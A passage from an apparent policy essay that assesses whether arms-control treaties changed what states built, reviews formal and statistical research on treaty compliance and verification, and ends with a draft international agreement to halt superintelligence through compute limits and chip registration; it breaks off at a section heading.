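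Negotiations on a chemical weapons ban put more pressure on the Soviet biological program than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The chemical ban would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet plants, so by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing when to destroy its biological stockpiles and filling lines. The Convention had not prompted such a discussion in fourteen years. However, the military obtained repeated extensions, and advanced research continued. Negotiators tried from 1995 to add inspections to the Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

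### Nixon's decision in 1969

The United States ended its program before the convention existed. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. The government destroyed the stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says the weapons had just become usable after 25 years of work, so Nixon did not end the program because it had failed technically. One official reason was that the weapons' effects were unpredictable. Officials also saw little military use for them because the country already had nuclear weapons.

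Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its aims when he announced the end of the American program. But he did not wait for the Soviet Union to agree, and the United States had little left to give up when it signed the convention in 1972.

This is a clear example of the selection effect. The United States had already stopped its program and the Soviet Union had already decided to expand its own, and the convention changed neither plan. If only the American case were counted, the treaty would appear to have produced perfect compliance. The convention may have mattered more later, by making it awkward for any president to restart the work, but no president is known to have wanted to.

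### Testing moves underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground explosions, and the nuclear powers continued testing underground. By the usual count, the United States carried out about 350 nuclear tests up to the end of 1963 and about 680 more before it stopped in 1992. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 by the end of 1963 and about 490 more by 1990. Both countries averaged more tests per year after the treaty than before it, although the earlier average includes a pause of almost three years. Neither country came close again to its total for 1962, when the two together set off about 175 explosions.

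Negotiators had wanted a complete ban but failed to agree on one, largely because of a dispute over inspections. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so foreign inspectors would have to visit the site in doubtful cases and look for evidence such as radioactive debris. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a commentary on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, reports that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

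Daley argues that each side's number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. Neither number was based on a calculation of how many visits would catch a cheat. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would spy, and American officials had to persuade a suspicious Senate. The gap was therefore hard to close, even though it looked small and Washington had earlier asked for as many as twenty visits. Khrushchev also believed that an American negotiator had already agreed to a very low number, which Washington denied, so he felt cheated when it asked for more. The two sides also hadn't settled how large an area inspectors could search or who would choose the site. That summer they dropped underground tests from the ban, which removed the need for inspectors.

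American military leaders would have made a complete ban difficult anyway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and Kennedy promised the Senate that it would. The treaty therefore hindered the designers of new warheads very little, unlike the designers of Orion, who needed to set off nuclear explosions above ground.

The treaty did end atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it first. Its role is open to argument, because the United States had held its last atmospheric test in November 1962 and the Soviet Union in December, months before the signing. But both had also stopped in 1958, without a treaty, and the Soviet Union had resumed in 1961 with its largest series yet. Neither country resumed atmospheric testing after 1963. France and China refused to sign because they still needed such tests, and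 continued them until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The difference between signers and non-signers therefore partly reflects which countries chose to sign, but the contrast with the pause that began in 1958 suggests that the treaty made the second pause last.

### Battleships and medium-range missiles return

The Washington Naval Treaty kept the major navies from starting most new battleships for almost fifteen years. It allowed Japan only three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and many Japanese officers resented this. As these officers gained influence, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could.

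In November 1937 Japan started building *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built. It displaced about 64,000 tons, where the treaty limit had been 35,000, and carried 18-inch guns like those planned for the ships Japan gave up in 1922. The Japanese navy had asked for the design in 1934, before the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The treaty had delayed such a ship but had not changed what the navy wanted. In the meantime, the navy had put money into cruisers and aircraft carriers.

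The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over cheating. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, which Russia denied. The United States also objected that China, which was not a party, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. In 2024 the U.S. Army took a launcher for missiles of this range to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new medium-range ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

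The new American missiles carry conventional warheads, unlike the Pershings. But the INF Treaty had banned the whole class regardless of warhead, and both countries had new missiles of that class within a few years. A ban on one range of missile lets a country keep the engineers and factories that make other ranges, as both did, so it can return to the banned range fairly quickly.

New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, the main obstacles to an extension were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear buildup.

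### Missile defense outlives the ABM Treaty

The United States closed the Grand Forks site in 1976, ending Safeguard, but the Army continued some missile defense research, which the ABM Treaty allowed. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from missiles, partly with weapons in space. The treaty forbade testing or deploying space-based, sea-based or mobile defenses, and his officials argued for years about how loosely they could interpret it.

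Some of the best testimony that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty held the United States back comes from officials who opposed it. *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013) presents speeches by those who organized the exit. Robert Joseph, who handled the matter for George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, said the treaty had "severely hampered" Reagan's missile defense program. By his account, three of the last four presidents under the treaty had wanted relief from it, and two of them failed to get it because advisers always had a reason to wait: leaving would upset allies or Congress, or endanger some other negotiation. Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national missile defense, but Russia refused, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn’t Stand Still* (2012).

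Joseph had a reason to exaggerate the treaty's effect, because people who believe in a technology would rather blame a treaty for its slow progress than the technology. He argued that critics who said defenses would never work were right only because the treaty prevented the necessary tests. Events since 2002 are a partial check on this claim, and they show that the technology was hard even without the treaty. The United States began placing interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 there and in California by the end of 2017. The interceptors hit their targets in only a little over half of their intercept tests, even though the tests were planned in advance.

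The 44 interceptors are fewer than half the 100 that the treaty had allowed, but it would still have forbidden them because they were in the wrong places and protected the whole country. Bush wanted them to defend against small attacks from countries such as North Korea, a threat that hardly existed when Nixon signed the treaty. The missile defense program that returned in 2002 therefore differed from Safeguard in its purpose and in its interceptors, which destroyed warheads by hitting them, without a nuclear explosion.

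### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Donald Trump went much further in January 2025, when he ordered a defense against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. Plans for the system, soon named Golden Dome, include interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty had banned.

Officials have since narrowed the first goal. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the program, said in September 2026 that it would prioritize defending against a surprise strike on national leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's plan to link mostly existing radars and interceptors by 2028 and add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035. Nobody has shown that the whole system works. The first large trials tested command links and software, according to DefenseScoop's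 *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed ground tests of parts for the orbital interceptors, such as thrusters and data links. Flight tests are to start in 2027, when each team must show that it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes before it decides whether to order a full constellation.

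The program's most immediate problem is funding. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November 2026 that contracts already covered all of it. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in the ordinary defense budget and another $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had indicated by September that the extra money was unlikely.

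In November the Senate's appropriators proposed about $9.8 billion for Golden Dome through the ordinary budget instead. They supported the program but wrote that relying on one-time money "threatens the success" of the effort, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Republicans led the committee, as Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026) notes. Holmes said she was not worried, but Guetlein had warned in August that the funding dispute put the program in jeopardy.

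The cost of the finished system is also in dispute. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a defense that would meet every requirement of Trump's order. The two estimates probably cover different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design. No treaty limits Golden Dome, but it faces the same obstacle Safeguard did in 1975, a Congress that doubts whether the plan is worth the money. So far, though, Congress is arguing about how to pay for the program, not whether to have it.

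### Why Orion did not come back

Missile defense had determined supporters throughout the thirty years of the ABM Treaty. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, campaigned for it from the early 1980s and in 1995 called for the treaty's end. The Army had a missile defense agency and Reagan created another organization, so the government always had engineers with current knowledge and officials with a budget to defend. When a new threat appeared, George W. Bush could choose from existing programs.

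Unlike these programs, Orion had no team or agency office to continue it after 1965. No new enemy or mission revived interest in the spacecraft, and nobody sponsored even the underground tests that the Partial Test Ban Treaty permitted. If the treaty had been the only obstacle, somebody should have wanted to continue at least the work that was still legal.

The comparison somewhat understates the effect of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which is still in force, because leaving it would have far worse consequences. To end the ABM Treaty, Bush needed to deal mainly with one other government, and Russia accepted his decision calmly. The test ban has more than 120 parties, and an American exit would free the United States to fly Orion but invite others to test bombs in the open air. A president might want such a ship a good deal and still decide that it wasn't worth that risk. No one has even proposed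 leaving the treaty to fly Orion, which suggests that demand for the ship was never strong enough to outweigh the risk.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of arms control can accept most of these cases and still argue that a temporary ban can be worth having. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and the INF Treaty thirty-one. Eliminating a missile for three decades removes the risk that it will start a war by accident in that time. The last SS-20s were gone by May 1991, three months before hard-line officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev, so nobody had to worry about who controlled them during the coup attempt. Fallout from atmospheric tests fell steeply after 1963, which would have been a benefit even if testing had resumed in 1990.

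The reasons for a weapon may also disappear during a delay. The United States had aimed its Pershing missiles at the Soviet Union, which dissolved while the INF Treaty was in force. But support for a weapon can grow during a delay too. Japan's government was less willing to limit its navy in 1934 than in 1922, after people who wanted larger ships had come to power.

Opponents say restraint can leave a country worse off in the meantime. Joseph claimed that the Soviet Union's greatest nuclear buildup followed the signing of the ABM Treaty, and that the American withdrawal did no harm, since Putin announced deep cuts on the day Bush gave notice. The buildup did happen, but the Soviet Union had begun developing its multiple-warhead missiles before the treaty was signed in 1972, so it is hard to blame the treaty for them. Later events weaken his claim about the withdrawal. Russia abandoned a treaty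 banning land-based missiles with multiple warheads the day after the withdrawal took effect, and in 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defenses.

The value of a delay also depends on whether the treaty caused it. The evidence for this is fairly good for *Yamato* and the medium-range missiles, because governments started building soon after they were free to. It is weaker for American missile defense, because the technology was not ready for much of the period. The Soviet biological program expanded for most of the convention's first two decades, so the treaty did not delay it, and the countries that kept the ban did not know what they would have had to defend against.

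## Models and statistics on whether treaties change what states build

The conclusions so far about Orion, Safeguard and the other programs come from individual case histories. Political scientists have also used formal models and statistics on many states to study whether treaties change what states build.

### When compliance means little

By the early 1990s a group of political scientists and legal scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties, although other states seldom punish violations. Two of them, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, blamed most violations on vague wording, governments' limited capacity or unexpected social and economic change. They thought consultation and technical help would do more good than sanctions.

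Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties, but argued that this may only be because most treaties require little of them. They imagine a school board member who has helped to cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She decides that rehearsing is useless because her orchestras make no more mistakes over fifteen concerts than those in a district that kept its rehearsals, but they may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

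Downs and his coauthors define the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what the state would have done without it. They use tariffs to show why depth matters. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them. Each benefits if both comply, but each would do even better for a while by keeping its own tariff high. As the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit. The threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to keep both countries to a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat never to cooperate again cannot keep them to a cut of more than about 37 percent.

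Much of the arms control record fits this argument. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles froze American and Soviet land-based launchers at about their existing number. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed 40 percent more land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Downs and colleagues admit that the INF Treaty and later treaties cutting long-range weapons went further. They doubt that these treaties count against their argument, because the Soviet political system needed for the comparison no longer existed. This reply is weaker for the United States, which scrapped its own missiles without a similar change in its political system.

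They describe the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious and most violated arms control agreement ever made. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. They also list *Yamato*, a poor example because Japan started building it after the treaty's limits had ended.

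Enforcement can make a demanding rule work. For more than twenty years, tanker operators ignored international limits on dumping oil at sea, discharging three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and operators lost about $20,000 for each day a ship was detained for not having them. Nearly all owners installed the tanks, although they were expensive and left less room for cargo.

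A treaty's depth is hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and his coauthors suggest estimating this baseline from the situation at signing or from the trend beforehand. The two methods give different answers for Safeguard. The Army was building at two missile fields in May 1972, so by the first method the treaty made the United States give up one site. By the second, the treaty's effect may have been smaller, since Congress had already been cutting the plan and might have continued.

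### A worked example: how long cheating must stay hidden

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how detection and the temptation to cheat interact. Two states agree to halt a weapons program. The halt is worth 3 a year to each state, and an arms race is worth 0. A state that cheats in secret gets 8 a year until the other finds out, and then 0 forever, because the race resumes. Each state values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year.

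Keeping the deal yields 3 a year, and with each year valued at 0.9 times the one before, the total is 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Cheating yields 8 a year while it stays hidden, so *n* hidden years are worth 8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9). That is 27.5 for four years and 32.8 for five. Cheating is worth more than keeping the deal only if it stays hidden for at least five years, so inspectors can take up to four years to detect it and still remove the incentive to cheat.

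Now suppose two undetected years are enough to finish the weapon, and that having it brings a single prize of 40. The prize arrives at the start of the third year, so it is worth 40 × 0.81 = 32.4 today.

| Years before detection | Value of cheating | Value with the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 59.9 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 65.2 |

Completing the weapon is now worth more by itself than keeping the deal forever. Inspectors who need three or four years to detect cheating would have deterred it before, but they are now too slow, because they must detect it before the weapon is complete.

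Inspections can deter cheating even if they aren't certain to catch it. If inspectors have the same chance of catching a cheater at the end of each year, a chance of about 19 percent is enough without the prize. They need about 39 percent with the prize, and about 55 percent if the prize is 100.

The example assumes that the other state responds as soon as it detects cheating, but governments are often slower. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense research organization skeptical of arms control, officials in Washington are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty ended five years after the United States first accused Russia of violating it. A cheater loses nothing until the other state responds, so the relevant delay runs from the first violation to the response. In the example, a state that responds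 by ending the deal also gives up its own 3 a year.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Better inspectors always help in that example, but in practice an inspector who can find a hidden weapon can find other secrets too. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. They ask why states don't avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing at the start on whatever outcome it would produce. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

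Their model has one state that may arm and another that may watch it and respond, either by attacking or by arming too. (In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both can arm.) In the simplest version, a deal can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. In each period, secret work costs k and has a chance λ of producing the weapon, which is worth G more than being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the other state could offer as a reward for restraint. The cheater loses it if the work succeeds and the weapon becomes known, or if the work fails and the other state detects it, which happens with chance τ. As before, δ is the weight on the next period.

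More monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet. If inspections revealed only cheating, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough for a deal. This holds even if one state could build a decisive weapon quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower state would be no worse off after a violation than with no deal.

Inspections may show where a country is weak. Beyond a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting those weaknesses in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal. Monitoring must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states cannot make a deal that would work.

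Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most vivid case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. Its intelligence officers had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also have helped it overthrow Saddam.

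The same argument explains why governments limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, and the British Admiralty thought in 1932 that inspectors were "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors. British ministers feared the inspectors would discover what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

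In the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but later realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The negotiators reached an agreement after they narrowed inspections of missile production to one plant in each country. The Americans also designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

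These cases show that governments worried about exposure, but they are weaker evidence that the worry was decisive. A military that dislikes an agreement can always object that inspectors will spy. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the problem of exposure explains, since some of those governments wanted to be stronger than their rivals at almost any price.

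The theory also only partly explains the Biological Weapons Convention, which both superpowers signed although neither could monitor the other. The Soviet Union violated the treaty from the start, so in the model's terms it was never a working deal. The model can explain why such a treaty fails to stop a program, but not why governments sign it.

The theory better fits the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned explosions that governments could mostly detect from a distance but left out underground ones, which would have required inspectors.

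### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Inspection is harder when a forbidden object resembles a legal one. British officials complained in 1921 of the "narrow line between commercial and military aviation", since a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. If that alone prevented agreement, there would be no arms control, so the paper examines how the overlap affects the information states need from each other and the information they must reveal.

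They separate two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. When it is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect a violation. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, a state that proves its compliance may also reveal many unrelated secrets. In terms of the earlier model, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of monitoring, and high integration lowers the maximum.

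War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies this to missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian counterpart. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. According to the commentary, this is only part of the reason that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, because negotiators also disagreed about trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

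The argument fits the programs that treaties demonstrably stopped, such as the battleship *Washington* and the SS-20 missile, which were easy to recognize. The Army's rifle-mounted laser, like the fermenter, was harder to recognize, because lasers for measuring distance and for blinding people can look alike.

Governments can also ban a technology's civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention that between the wars the powers could have made limits on mechanized armies easier to check by forbidding all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The cost to their economies would have been enormous, and the model leaves such bargains out. The Partial Test Ban Treaty did ban a civilian use. It forbade both weapons tests and peaceful nuclear explosions, which are hard to tell from weapons tests. Having a treaty that states could verify without inspectors therefore meant giving up, among other things,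 Orion's flights to Mars.

### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

The models show why a treaty might change little. Researchers need data on many countries over many years to measure the actual effect, and arms control has few of either. One of the most instructive disputes over whether treaties change behavior is therefore about currency rules.

Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's governing agreement commits a country to let people make payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. Members choose when to accept this obligation and cannot formally withdraw their acceptance. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict such payments than comparable countries that had not.

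von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. She found that countries changed their behavior before they signed. Among those approaching signature, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent, and in the last four years before signing they already behaved like countries that had signed. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The two groups differ from the start, so a comparison of their health says little about the treatment.

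Von Stein estimated three equations together to allow for differences between countries that are hard to measure, such as how firmly a government believes in open markets. One equation predicts which countries sign, another how often signatories impose restrictions, and the third how often other countries do. If countries that are more likely to sign than their measured traits would suggest are also less likely to impose restrictions, some unmeasured cause probably explains both. She found a strong correlation of this kind among signatories. After she corrected for it, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing later. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect found by the standard method.

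She argues that Article VIII works mostly as a screen. The IMF usually urges a country to sign only after the country has removed most of its restrictions, so investors can use the signature to identify which governments are serious.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. If breaking a promise damages a government's reputation, only governments that intend to comply will sign, and after signing they will try harder than others when compliance becomes difficult. A government might also lift restrictions early to be ready to sign, in which case part of the change before signature is an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because countries behaved best in the year of signing and then slipped, whereas a government worried about its reputation would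 have had more reason to be careful after signing.

Simmons and Hopkins also found faults in her statistics. She had assumed a particular distribution for the unmeasured causes, an assumption nobody can check. One of her variables predicted signature perfectly, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. When they ran her model without the correction for selection, the estimated effect one year after a country's last restriction was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 with the correction. Most of the drop from 27 points to 12.9 therefore came from her other choices, mainly how she had allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

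They preferred to match similar countries. For 66 countries that signed, they looked for others that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in trade, income, democracy and other respects. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so it includes von Stein's 13. For the year of signing, the estimate was 17.7 points, and the interval just includes zero.

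Matching can only make countries alike on traits that have been measured. Simmons and Hopkins used open capital markets and membership in the world trade system as signs of a government's political will, but they acknowledge that other hidden causes may remain. Their result is good evidence that signing goes together with better behavior even among very similar countries, but weaker evidence that signing caused the behavior. The interval is also wide enough to include a small effect.

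The disagreement about early compliance matters for arms control because governments often act before they sign. Britain stopped work on its battle cruisers within a week of Hughes's offer, before it signed the Washington treaty. A statistician using von Stein's approach would tend to attribute this to British preferences, while Simmons and Hopkins would be readier to credit the expected treaty. The timing favors Simmons and Hopkins in this case, but researchers working with a dataset of a hundred countries don't check the dates for each one.

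### The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty

The best-known statistical work on an arms control treaty concerns the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise in it never to acquire them, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

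That record proves little by itself, because most members may never have wanted nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they estimated the likelihood that it had ratified the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, then matched members with nonmembers that were similar in this likelihood and in other respects. In the matched sample, the chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for nonmembers and 1.14 percent for members. If this difference is causal, the treaty reduced the risk by about five-sixths.

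CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's result the most credible statistical answer so far but questions whether it settles the matter. Some NPT members never wanted nuclear weapons, some wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, and some now have leaders who regret that their country joined. These members all look the same in the data, and those that want a weapon have strong reasons to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their result. That is reassuring, but a secret desire for nuclear weapons could be that large.

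The data are also thin because few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programs started and stopped. Reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. The CSIS commentary suggests that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term economists use when no available data could separate a cause from everything that accompanies it. A natural experiment would help, but governments are not assigned to the NPT at random. Historical case studies can recover some of what leaders wanted, but secrecy about program dates is a problem for them too.

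More recent work has not removed this obstacle. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, also judges the nonproliferation regime a surprising success. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that the NPT prevented some programs, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The effect is also mostly on whether countries begin a weapons program, which is a different decision from whether to end one that has already cost billions, such as the United States' Safeguard program.

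### From averages to Orion and Safeguard

Even if researchers agreed on the average effect of treaties, that would not show whether a treaty ended a particular program. In the smallest estimate that Simmons and Hopkins accept for Article VIII, a country one year past its last restriction has a 24 percent chance of restricting payments again if it has not signed and an 11 percent chance if it has. Out of 100 such signatories, 89 would comply. If signing never makes a country behave worse, 76 of those would have complied anyway and 13 complied because of the treaty, but those 13 cannot be identified from the data.

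Orion doesn't belong to a group of cases for which anyone could calculate such an average. Only the United States funded a project of this kind, and no comparable country outside the Partial Test Ban Treaty was designing a similar ship. A dataset on the treaty would count nuclear tests and show the United States complying in space every year since 1963. The United States would have done so for several years anyway, because Orion's engineers had no engine ready to fly.

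Safeguard shows how the treaty's apparent effect depends on what researchers count as a program. A researcher could record the whole twelve-site plan as one program that ended under the ABM Treaty, which would make the treaty look powerful. Another could record each site separately. Malmstrom would then count as an effect of the treaty, but Grand Forks would not, because the treaty allowed it. Researchers could disagree about the sites that the Senate had refused to fund. Choosing between these methods requires deciding from the archives what the treaty did, which is what the statistics were supposed to measure.

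The models are limited in a different way, because they treat each country as a single decision-maker that weighs the benefits of arming against the risk of being caught. This is reasonable for explaining why a treaty survives, but less helpful for explaining why NASA would not pay for Orion or why the Senate voted to close most of Grand Forks. The people who made those decisions were not considering whether to cheat, and most were arguing about what the money would buy.

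## Draft treaties and technical studies on halting AI

Treaties most clearly stopped weapons that an inspector could recognize, such as battleships and SS-20 missiles. An agreement to halt AI would have to control computing. Developers train a modern AI model by using thousands of specialized chips to repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model, known as inference, uses the same kind of chips. Inspectors would have little to look for under a treaty that simply banned superintelligence, because nobody can reliably tell before training what a new model will be able to do.

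The fullest draft treaty restricts what developers need to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, also published the proposal in the proceedings of a conference in July 2026. The draft is severe because they think that superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10 percent chance of this would justify a halt, for decades if necessary.

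### A coalition of two

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, organize inspections and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to include nearly every other state. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, but would normally not sell chips, or the machines for making them, to non-members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its place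 in any treaty that includes China is uncertain. It already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and the draft proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

### Limits on training compute

The draft's central rules concern training compute, the total number of calculations used to build a model, counted in FLOP.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
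|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

A developer in the middle band would have to show the inspectors its training code and data. Either country's inspectors could refuse consent, and the technical body could pause a training run if the model developed worrying abilities.

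The ban would have applied to leading models from the start. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues, who call their numbers guesses, set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. They would rather limit what a model can do, but inspectors can measure compute in advance.

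### Registering and watching the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, place it in a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips but would need approval to move them, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

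The size limit follows from the compute limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at low precision, and training typically uses at most half of that, so 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. At that rate, a small unregistered cluster could cross the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the main ban's limit of 10²⁴. The limit on further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, is easier to break, because 16 chips would reach it in about ten weeks.

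Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data center, which is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chip industry is a partial exception.

Inside the declared facilities, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show whether the chips were running permitted models or training forbidden ones. If the technical body could not tell which, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

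### Limits on research

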